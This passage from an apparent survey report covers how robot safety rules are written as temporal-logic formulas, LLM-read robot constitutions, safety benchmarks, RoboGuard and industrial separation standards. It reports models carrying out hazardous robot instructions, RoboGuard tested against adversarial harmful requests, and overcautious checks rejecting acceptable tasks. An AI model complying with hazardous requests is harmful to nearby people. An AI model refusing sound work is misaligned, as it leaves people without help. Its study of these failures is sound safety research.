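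The catalogue of questions limits which rules the translator can produce. The translator's accuracy is the probability that the catalogue covers the intended formula, multiplied by the probability of a correct translation when it does. On one benchmark, the catalogue covered 674 of 678 formulas (99.4%) and the translator got 80.0% right, so nearly all its errors came from wrong answers to the questions. The catalogue for a mine rover includes □(person → hold), which makes the rover hold still whenever a person is nearby. It also includes blasting deadlines of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, so an operator who needs a 45-second deadline can't specify one. A second version of the translator builds formulas level by level without a catalogue, but takes about 7.5 seconds per instruction on the Raspberry Pi.

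### Connecting words to a robot's vocabulary

People often use names that aren't in the robot's software. A worker might tell a warehouse robot to take a "bookbag" to "shipping", when the software has only the names "backpack" and "loading_dock". *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the translator a "system signature", which lists the robot's predicates, the things they can apply to and the type of each thing. The translator first chooses a predicate, such as "deliver", and then considers only things of the right type for that predicate.

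This step makes a large difference. On sentences about a warehouse, an earlier system called Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time, but only 38.8% of its formulas were still correct when the names also had to match, compared with 95.0% of GinSign's. When the researchers trained GinSign on two settings and tested it on a third, its score for choosing the right things fell to between 61 and 68 out of 100.

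GinSign connects English words to names in the robot's software, but somebody still has to connect those names to sensor data. Matching "person" to a predicate called person_nearby wouldn't have helped the robot that avoided heat sources. GinSign also doesn't handle numbers or time limits.

### Comparing candidate formulas

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use the fact that programs can compare the meanings of formulas exactly. Their method has four steps:

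1. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, translate the sentence into four formulas.
2. A program turns each formula into an automaton and finds runs that some of the formulas allow and others forbid.
3. A language model judges whether each of these runs fits the English sentence.
4. The translators receive the judgments and revise their formulas. The process repeats until the formulas largely agree.

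For the sentence about the play area, the second step could find the run that goes through A to B. Judging one run is easier than writing a whole formula, but the judge would still have to guess what the user meant. If all four translators make the same mistake, the process finds no disagreement and stops at once.

The researchers tried the method on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. The sentences in a standard benchmark average nine words. The four first attempts at translation all had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences, but only 25% of the sections of law.

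### What does a high score measure?

These are some of the main results:

| Translator | Benchmark | Score | Baseline | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GinSign, English and colleagues | VLTL-Bench, warehouse | 95.0% | Lang2LTL, 38.8% | Formulas equivalent to the reference, with the right names |
| ClarifySTL, Fang and colleagues | DeepSTL | 67.1% | KGST, 52.8% | Symbols that match the reference |
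| ReasonSTL, Ye and colleagues | STL-Bench, English | 51% | Claude Opus 4.7, 26% | Formulas that match the reference |
| NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues | ConfoNL, without disputed sentences | 96.4% | Ordinary prompting, 93.4% | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
| Multiple-choice translator, Schön and colleagues | Mine Rover | 95.4% | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 83.6% | Formulas equivalent to the reference |

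These scores all come from comparing formulas with reference answers, so they don't show a physical robot obeying a translated rule. On this evidence, translation by language models gets the lowest grade for use on real robots.

The scores also depend on how strict the comparison is. When people judged 100 of the English answers in STL-Bench by meaning, ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 tied at 53% correct. The automatic comparison had apparently rejected about half of Claude's correct formulas because they used different names or an equivalent form, so ReasonSTL's large lead in that comparison mostly reflected its training in the benchmark's conventions.

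Fang and colleagues' measure counts matching symbols, so it can score a wrong formula too highly. Replacing "always" with "eventually" changes only one symbol, but a robot that had to avoid people at all times would then have to avoid them only once. They therefore also tested the formulas on sample signals, where ClarifySTL's formulas gave the same result as the reference formulas 82.7% of the time.

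Saha and colleagues checked four benchmarks and found that 76 of the 100 test items in one were also in its training data. Others had questionable reference formulas for sentences like "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. The reference formula lets the robot visit AP2 before AP1, although "first" suggests that it shouldn't. A translator trained on such formulas learns the annotators' preference, and one that requires the robot to visit AP1 first loses marks.

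When the researchers removed the sentences on which the strict and loose readings differ, NeuroSTAR's score on one set of synthetic sentences rose from 75.8% to 100%, and ordinary prompting's rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. Nearly all the apparent errors by both methods on that set had been on sentences whose meaning was open to dispute.

A high score therefore shows that a translator usually interprets sentences as the annotators did, but not that the user meant the same thing or that the rule was a good one. If a hospital sets a speed limit too high, a perfect translator will reproduce that limit.

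### What can checking add?

Some mistakes can be found without a reference formula. A satisfiability check determines whether any run could satisfy a formula. If none could, the formula contradicts itself. The same check can be applied to the formula's negation. If no run could satisfy the negation, every run satisfies the original formula, which therefore forbids nothing. One of NeuroSTAR's formulas for Virginia law had this fault. A synthesis program can also report that no controller could follow the rule, the kind of problem Raman and colleagues wanted to explain to users.

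A formula can pass all these checks and still be of little use. One section of Virginia law defines aggressive driving through a list of offences, such as speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR's list of predicates had no terms for the separate offences, so the system reduced the section to □¬ego_aggressive_driving, where "ego" is the self-driving car. Asimov's ban on injuring people could similarly be written as □¬injures, which would pass the same checks even with "injures" undefined.

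Example runs can reveal errors that logical checks miss, because people can judge a run without reading the formula. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing users the different routes a robot might take under each reading. For each of 106 formulas, Saha and colleagues took the shortest run that violated the formula and judged whether that run also broke the law. They judged that it did in 89 cases (84%).

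But a run that the formula forbids can't show what the formula wrongly allows. Virginia drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and remain stopped until it has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula requires the car to stop "eventually", and to stay stopped until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. A driver could ignore the siren, let the ambulance pass, and stop in the right-hand lane at a red light ten minutes later. This would satisfy the formula, because by then no ambulance is approaching and the duty to stay stopped ends at once. The LTL version of Asimov's inaction clause has the same weakness. Users would also need to see runs that the formula allows, and somebody would have to choose ones that expose such errors.

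Statistical methods can limit how often a translator is wrong. ConformalNL2LTL, a 2025 translator by David Sundarsingh and colleagues, uses conformal prediction, a general method for attaching guarantees to a model's answers. In a simple version, an engineer collects several hundred sentences with known formulas and has the translator score candidate formulas for each. The engineer then finds the cut-off score that the correct formula passes for about 95% of the sentences, and applies it to new sentences. If only one candidate passes, the robot can use it, and if several pass, it can ask the user.

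The guarantee is an average over sentences like those in the collection, so it may not hold for a nurse who phrases things differently. Annotators also supplied the "known" formulas and may have misunderstood the sentences. Even if the guarantee holds, the correct formula will be missing for about one sentence in twenty, with nothing to indicate which one.

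## Rules left in plain language: robot constitutions and ethics standards

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model reads before it decides what a robot should do. The model applies the English rules directly to each new situation, instead of relying on a translator to turn them into formulas once.

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues pointed out that nobody could simply give a robot the Three Laws. No program of the time could determine whether handing somebody a pair of scissors counted as injuring them. Given a rule and a description of a scene, large language models can now generate an answer about whether an action would break the rule, and vision-language models can generate the description from a camera image. The answers are not necessarily reliable.

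### Fifty-three robots with a constitution

The best-known early constitution comes from Google DeepMind. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, described a fleet of 53 one-armed robots that made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings over seven months, to collect training data. The robots' software proposed the tasks itself, so something had to stop it from proposing bad ones. The constitution had four parts:

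- **Foundational rules**, a modified version of Asimov's Three Laws.
- **Safety rules**, which discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment.
- **Embodiment rules**, which described the robot's limits. A robot with one arm shouldn't try to hold a fridge open and take out a drink.
- **Guidance**, an optional instruction from a person, such as to collect gardening tasks.

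Each attempt went like this:

1. A vision-language model described the camera image and named five objects in it.
2. A language model read the constitution and the description, and proposed tasks.
3. A language model read the constitution again, along with a list of what the robot could do, and accepted or rejected each task.
4. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random. Either the robot attempted it or a person did so by remote control.

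In a sample of 64 scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The check in step 3 rejected 17 of the 31. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The remote operators turned down the other 14 bad tasks.

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. This table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible:

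| Instructions for proposing tasks | No second check | Second check without the constitution | Second check with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constitution | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| With the constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

Asking a model to check the tasks again didn't help unless it was given the rules, so the improvement came from the constitution. But even with the constitution at both steps, five of the 30 remaining tasks were unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues warned that a model won't necessarily follow its prompt. They kept conventional safety controls on the robots and had one person supervise three to five robots at a time.

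### Comparing models with people

AutoRT's researchers wrote their constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models generate constitutions from real-world data and then amend the rules to add nuance. To compare the constitutions, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, which has 500,000 situations and three million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. The generated rules may have had an advantage, since they came from the same kind of data as the test.

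Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, is much smaller but has more carefully checked answers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, started from American emergency-room records. In one case, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The questions cover which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and what would happen if the robot immediately told the grandmother. The benchmark has 319 such cases in text, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that each come with a written limit on what the robot can do.

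The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time named the most likely injury in 92.3% of the text cases on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top models were right 74% of the time about the effect of an action and 66% of the time about how severe the danger would then be. A robot that has to obey the First Law has more need to judge actions well, because it has to choose what to do about the pill.

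The videos are an unusually direct test of the First Law's inaction clause. In each one, a situation turns dangerous and the model must identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average, and in 56% of the videos it came within half a second of the answer people gave. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a robot that overestimates the time it has by half a second will act too late to prevent the injury.

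The written limits gave the worst results. In one example, the robot's instructions state that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that heavier objects need both arms, and that it can't lift anything over 20. A user asks it to point to the objects it can handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the tests, and did worst on rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. A conventional program would always apply the 20-kilogram limit, but it would need the object's weight as input, and here the only evidence was a picture.

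Jindal and colleagues found that models did better when they reasoned for longer before answering, and that models trained further on such reasoning beat all the others on these tests. However, the researchers discarded cases on which their human raters disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but leaves out the cases where a written rule is hardest to apply.

### From judging a scene to running a robot

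Those models date from 2025. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and passes each step to another model that moves the motors. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it is significantly better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people. The new model halted a humanoid robot when somebody came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear.

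The release came with a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests decisions during a task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it measures whether the planning model refuses to request unsafe movements, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. This is closer to what a robot has to do than answering questions about a photograph. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, objects that such a test covers only the model and doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

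Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. That would rule out the hospital delivery robot. The company's overview of its approach, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, adds that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It treats the model's judgement as one of several layers of protection, all of them imperfect.

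A model can also recognise a danger and still follow the instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark that sorts 8,100 hazardous instructions by Asimov's Three Laws. Even models that were good at perceiving the hazards refused almost none of the instructions. In SafeAgentBench, an earlier test in simulated homes, models refused only 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions. The problem seems to persist in newer models, since *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), from October, concludes that the refusals language models learn for chat don't carry over to controlling a robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey from the same month, considers text-based safety tests useful but limited because they rarely cover what happens once a robot carries out a plan.

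### A model writes the rule and a checker enforces it

If models are good at interpreting rules and unreliable at following them, engineers can give the second job to something else. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, did this with RoboGuard, a program that sits between a robot and the language model that plans its tasks. It works in four steps:

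1. Before the robot goes into use, a designer writes a few general rules. In the tests there were three, which told the robot to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places, objects and people from its own camera and laser scanner.
3. A second language model, which never sees the user's requests, reads the rules and the map. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes constraints in linear temporal logic. If somebody is standing in region 2, for example, it might write □¬goto(region_2).
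4. A conventional program joins the constraints with "and", turns the result into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. A plan that satisfies the constraints goes ahead. Otherwise the program substitutes one that does.

The researchers tested RoboGuard against deliberate attempts to make the planner do harm. In simulation, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3%, and in the hardest test of the complete system it was 5.2%. On a physical Jackal, a wheeled robot about the size of a large suitcase, the share fell from 100% to zero over 35 harmful requests. The robot still carried out all ten safe tasks.

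Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the plan RoboGuard returns always satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the first model proposes. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the constraints are right, and a language model wrote them. All the failures came from that step. Some scenes required the model to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, and if it didn't, the checker had nothing to enforce. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

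The map is the other weak point. In one trial, someone asked the physical robot to find a person and collide with them. The map had no people in it yet, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, the model wrote a constraint that kept it away. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore needs an accurate map, and that LTL may not suit cases where safety depends on how a machine moves, such as how quickly it can brake. They suggest using another logic for those cases. Signal temporal logic would be an obvious choice.

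RoboGuard handles only part of the First Law. Like the military governor, it can block a harmful plan but can't start a rescue. Two 2026 papers on safety rules for robots controlled by AI models, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* and *LEASH*, cite both RoboGuard and the generated constitutions.

Plain-language rules get the middle grade for use on real robots because AutoRT and RoboGuard both ran on physical robots that used their own cameras to decide whether a rule applied. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is available to developers, but it doesn't raise the grade because its maker forbids safety-critical use.

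### China's proposed ethics standard

Governments also write rules for robots in plain language, and when a rule is mandatory, somebody has to decide what it means in practice. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a compulsory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. Zhou and Zhang (2026) list its planned requirements in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The public can comment on the plan to write the standard from 3 to 9 December, so the exact wording is still to come.

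The standard is one of nine that the ministry plans to make mandatory for humanoids, and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it, according to Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026). It would cover robots that work closely with people, for instance in home care and childcare. In August the ministry had proposed creating at least 100 key standards for the humanoid industry by 2028, according to Yan's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

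Several of the planned clauses translate easily into temporal logic. (The time limits in the formulas are invented.)

| Clause | A possible formula | What somebody still has to define |
|---|---|---|
| The robot identifies itself as a robot for as long as it is on | □(on → notice) | What counts as a notice, such as a light or a spoken reminder |
| One touch turns off its emotional mode | □(touched → ◇≤1 second mode off) | Which behaviour belongs to the emotional mode |
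| The user confirms intimate physical contact in advance | □(intimate contact → confirmed) | Which contact is intimate, and how long a confirmation lasts |
| The robot deletes stored data within a time limit | □(stored → ◇≤30 days deleted) | The limit |

The identity notice is the easiest to check because it depends only on the robot's own state. The off switch is harder to check because, if a language model produces everything the robot says, turning off the "mode" might change a software setting while the robot still calls its owner "my dear". An inspector would have to test what the robot says as well as the setting.

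Consent needs the most care. A care robot that lifts people out of the bath touches them intimately all day, and asking before every movement would be unbearable. The robot also has to track where its hands are on a person's body. It can record only a proxy for consent, as the ALMI robot did when it listened for a spoken yes or no. A resident with dementia may press "confirm" without understanding the question, and a monitor would still report that the robot had followed the rule.

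Some other clauses can be checked without formal logic. An inspector can examine a robot's hardware for a unique identifier that nobody can alter, and can check whether the robot encrypts biometric data.

Two clauses are hard to treat this way. One limits "excessive emotional companionship" and the other forbids robots to induce emotional dependence. Engineers could replace "excessive" with a daily cap, such as two hours of conversation. That would be easy to check, but it would cut off a widower who enjoys talking about football all afternoon and allow a robot to spend ten minutes every evening persuading him that nobody else cares about him.

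Dependence is harder still, because "induce" is a claim about causes. If a man talks only to his robot, the robot may have isolated him, or he may have bought it because he was already isolated. Finding out would require comparing his life with how he would have lived without the robot, which a recording of a single run can't show. "Through inaction" causes the same difficulty for temporal logic. The mind-reading robot in Asimov's "Liar!", which told people whatever they wanted to hear, could have satisfied all four formulas in the table while breaking both of these clauses.

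China's science ministry had published ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots two days earlier, on 30 November, and they divide in the same way. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry a prominent marker identifying them as robots, and that people should be able to suspend, adjust or end their operation. Both requirements are testable. Robots must also not "deliberately imitate human identity" in ways that could cause confusion, which depends on intention, presumably the designer's. Developers of robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, neither of which is measured by any sensor.

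### Judgement or proof?

The main argument for leaving rules in plain language is that they cover cases nobody formalised. An engineer is unlikely to define a predicate for a toddler with his grandmother's pill in his mouth, but a model given the rule "do not let people come to harm" can apply it to that case. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that conventional methods usually rely on precise specifications for known environments, and a home is seldom a known environment. Plain rules also let the people affected take part. A nurse can read a constitution and object to a line of it, which she could not do if the rules were written in temporal logic.

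The advantage of formulas is that they give the same answer every time and allow proof. The check that used AutoRT's constitution was less consistent. It caught 55% of the unsuitable tasks in ordinary scenes and between 67% and 94% in difficult ones, depending on how the researchers had asked for the tasks. Occasional errors also add up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which results in 100 mistakes daily. A manufacturer that has to meet a mandatory standard also needs to know in advance whether its robot will pass, which is difficult if the result depends on which model is used to apply the rule.

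Defenders of plain-language rules can reply that a formula with the wrong threshold is wrong every time, and that its proof doesn't cover sensor errors. Many robots now rely on vision models to detect people, so a formula about people is subject to some of the same uncertainty as a plain-language rule. This weakens the case for formulas, but if the camera detects a person, a checker will reliably slow the robot down, while a language model might not.

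When people can foresee and measure a danger, such as excessive speed near a person or the failure of an essential switch, there is little reason to ask a language model to judge it each time. For everything else, the model's judgement is better than no rule, and the safest arrangement is to let it add restrictions but never lift one. A mistaken or manipulated model then can't remove a protection that engineers have proved. It can still be too cautious, as when AutoRT's check rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The researchers lost only some data, but a care robot that was equally cautious might leave a resident lying on the floor because lifting her looked risky.

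## What standards and products adopted, and who did the work

None of the representations described so far earned the highest grade for use on real robots, which requires adoption in products or standards. Industry did adopt a version of the First Law as a calculation in metres and seconds, which requires a robot to stay far enough from a person to stop before touching them. Factory safety specialists wrote this rule, rather than the researchers who set out to build ethical machines.

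### Counting the machines

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched for published designs of machines that explicitly take ethics into account. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Their tables have 50 entries, which divide by ethical theory like this:

| Basis of the machine's decisions | Entries |
|---|---|
| Duties and rules | 15 |
| Consequences | 9 |
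| The details of each case, without general rules | 2 |
| A mixture of theories | 12 |
| Whichever theory the user chooses | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

In 15 entries, researchers compared the machine's output with a standard such as the law or the judgement of experts or ordinary people. Nine had a proof, and one had both a test and a proof. Fourteen had only informal evidence such as worked examples, and eleven had no evaluation.

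About a quarter of these systems used a real or simulated robot, and only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, someone had to describe the situation by hand, so the problem of grounding those descriptions in sensor data rarely came up.

The other survey of that year, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, compares ten implementations. Three had user studies and five had simulations, including two that had both. The other four had neither. The usual test was a dilemma such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody steers it towards one person. The survey found no generally accepted test cases, and engineers used dilemmas because they had nothing better. Dilemmas are a poor substitute because they supply all the facts in advance. Tolmeijer and colleagues also note that such cases are extremely rare, and that people agree on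 how a machine should behave in many ordinary settings.

Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed a different literature, on the formal specification and verification of robots. Of 63 papers from 2007 to 2018, 27 stated the robot's required properties in temporal logic. Model checking appeared in 32, and theorem proving and runtime monitoring in three each. The survey's list of formalisms does not include deontic logic, which was used in five of the entries surveyed by Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose own list of techniques leaves out temporal logic. At least two papers appear in both surveys, both by Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators, who model-checked the consequence engine and the pilotless aircraft.

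These are counts of papers, so a logic that is popular in them may still be rare in products. Luckcuck and colleagues reported that robot developers resisted formal methods, which they saw as a complicated extra step that prolonged the work and added no value. Few of the papers produced a runnable program from the specification, and models written for one tool often didn't work in another.

A more recent review, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), examined 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or ethics. The review groups the studies by area of safety rather than by logic or ethical theory, so it doesn't update the earlier figures.

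### The First Law as industry wrote it

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. The first part appeared in 2006, and a two-part edition followed in 2011, before many robots worked beside people without a fence. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, covered such work in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated much of it.

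One method in ISO/TS 15066 is speed and separation monitoring. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give its formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap allowed between a robot and a person. With the notation simplified, it is:

*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Suppose that a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that the specification assumes. The robot is moving towards the person at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to stop. (The robot's figures and the allowances below are illustrative.)

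| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| *R* | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| *B* | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.20 m |
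| *Z* | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| *S* | The protective separation distance | Sum | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. The formula also fixes the invented rule for the factory arm, which broke its speed limit because the rule didn't allow for braking.

Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest safe speed at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the robot in the example always brakes equally hard, it may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 1.19 metres away and at about 0.65 from 0.9 metres, and it must be standing still at 0.46 metres. Another option is to build the rule into the controller as a control barrier function, a limit that tightens as the robot nears the edge of its safe states. In *Embedding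 ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the function predicts how close the robot and the person would get while the robot stopped. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant, so the allowance *C* has to cover any jerkier movement.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that a work cell can use, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot moves at full speed while everyone is outside the outer zone. It slows in proportion to the distance as somebody crosses that zone, and stops when they reach the inner one.

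A scanner like this reacts to any object, so the robot also slows down for a passing delivery vehicle. Himmelsbach and colleagues want to avoid this by adding thermal cameras, which detected people up to four metres away, and letting the robot come closer to machines than to people. This approach has the same weakness as the robot that avoided heat sources. The researchers note that clothes, helmets and masks hide body heat. If the system mistook a well-covered worker for a vehicle, it would let the robot come too close.

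### When the numbers change

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the values used to compute it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres when a robot's reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, its brakes weaken and its sensors become less accurate. A robot two metres from a person, which previously had 10 centimetres to spare, is then 86 centimetres too close. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 of the extra 0.956 metres. They increase the required distance in two ways, because the robot travels further before it stops and the person keeps walking in the meantime.

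People can also shorten the distance by choosing a convenient value for how fast a person approaches. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. ISO 13855, a related standard for positioning sensors, uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. The robot in the paper took 0.23 seconds to react and stop, so using 2.0 would have added about 28 centimetres to the distance.

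Humanoids are harder still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) considers a humanoid working behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks them. The robot has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the curtain. The researchers could use the worst stopping time they had measured to calculate a safety distance, but they did not call it certified.

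### When contact is allowed

ISO/TS 15066 has a second method, power and force limiting, for robots that work so close to people that contact is normal. It restricts how hard the robot may hit a person. The permitted energy is *F*²/(2*k*), where *F* is the largest force the body part may receive and *k* is its stiffness.

As an example with invented values, suppose *F* is 100 newtons and *k* is 50,000 newtons per metre, which gives an energy of 0.1 joules. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and the part of the body it hits has an effective mass of 1.25 kilograms, the collision behaves as if a single mass of 1 kilogram were moving. The robot may then move no faster than about 0.45 metres per second. The limits in the specification are stricter than Asimov's "may not injure" because they rest largely on measurements of when volunteers began to feel pain.

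The standard also requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool, because a sharp tool can injure someone even when the robot stays within the force limits.

### Where the rule applies

The separation rule covers the First Law's ban on injuring people, at least by collision, but not its ban on letting them come to harm "through inaction". A robot that stops complies with the rule even if a shelf is about to fall on the worker in front of the robot. Safety takes priority over orders more simply than in any of the logics, because a protective stop interrupts whatever task the robot is doing.

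The rule also applies in far fewer places than Asimov's. Hartmann and colleagues report that the part of ISO 10218 for robot makers excludes military, law-enforcement and medical robots, consumer products, service robots that deal with the public and equipment for lifting people. The part for companies that install robots has similar exclusions, including law enforcement and defence (Standards New Zealand, *ISO 10218-2:2025*, 2025) and places that the public or "non-working adults" can enter (ISO, 2025). The standard would therefore not cover the military governor, the ALMI robot in its owner's kitchen or a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

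Adoption is wide in factories. Britain adopted the second part of ISO 10218 unchanged and withdrew the 2011 edition, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the United States and Canada were preparing their own versions. The highest grade therefore goes to a numerical limit that software or a safety circuit enforces while the robot runs.

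### One standard for cars and two for ethics

Self-driving cars have a partial equivalent in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It lists the assumptions that a car's safety model must make about how other road users could reasonably behave, such as how hard the car in front might brake. That braking value is *B* in the RSS formula for following distance. Under the standard, developers must choose the value themselves, and they don't have to use RSS. A regulator can therefore ask two companies for their assumptions and compare them, but a car whose developer completed the list could still follow too closely.

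Two other standards deal directly with ethics. BS 8611, a British guide from 2016 that BSI revised in 2023, asks designers to look for "ethical hazards", such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on the robot, as they already look for physical ones. It treats people, not robots, as responsible, which is close to what Murphy and Woods proposed in place of the First Law. IEEE 7007, from 2021, is an ontology, a set of formal definitions of concepts and the relations between them. It covers terms such as norms, accountability and ethical violations, so that different programs can use them the same way.

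| Document | Intended users | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Robot makers and the companies that install robots | Calculate a limit and test whether the robot keeps it |
| IEEE 2846 | Developers of self-driving cars, and regulators | Check that a safety model includes the necessary assumptions |
| BS 8611 | Designers and people who assess risks | Find ethical hazards and decide how to reduce them |
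| IEEE 7007 | Programmers of robots that reason with stored knowledge | Give ethical terms a shared formal meaning |

The two ethics standards cover much more of what people mean by harm, including the hurt feelings in "Liar!". But BS 8611 is guidance, so a robot can't pass or fail it, and a program could use all the definitions in IEEE 7007 and still behave badly. IEEE 7007 is an ontology, and it may also have few users. Luckcuck and colleagues found only four papers in their core set that used ontologies to describe a robot system, and little evidence of tools to support ontologies.

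### The law that gives standards their force

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is due to replace the directive that now governs machines sold there. Several of its duties concern robots:

- A machine that operates with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it is meant to move.
- Manufacturers must prevent dangerous contact between people and moving parts, and must also consider the psychological stress of working with the machine.
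- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety decisions, and these records must be kept for a year.
- An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour".

The duty about stress goes beyond collisions, but manufacturers will find stress harder to measure than stopping distance. The duty about learning components could affect robots that rely on an AI model to judge whether an action is safe. That depends largely on whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development but no longer changes after sale.

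The regulation states what manufacturers must achieve, and technical standards supply the detail. If a machine follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to implement a good separation formula, but gets no such benefit from a proof in deontic logic. China's draft ethics standard would go further by making its requirements compulsory.

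### Four groups and their tests of success

Who did the work helps explain the pattern of adoption. The US Navy, Air Force and Army all supported early research on robots that obey rules. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged funding from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and their own university. An Air Force laboratory partly funded the hospital proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues, and the Army Research Office supported the governor for military robots.

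The funding did not determine the examples. Weld and Etzioni wrote about a pothole and a computer disk, and the Air Force paper is set in an intensive care unit. Only the Army's project was about weapons. But research grants go to new ideas, and these papers appeared in venues that value novelty, such as AAAI's 1994 conference. Bringsjord and colleagues judged success by whether they had a proof. A theorem prover that settles a problem with two robots and four possible outcomes counts as a research result, even if no hospital could install it.

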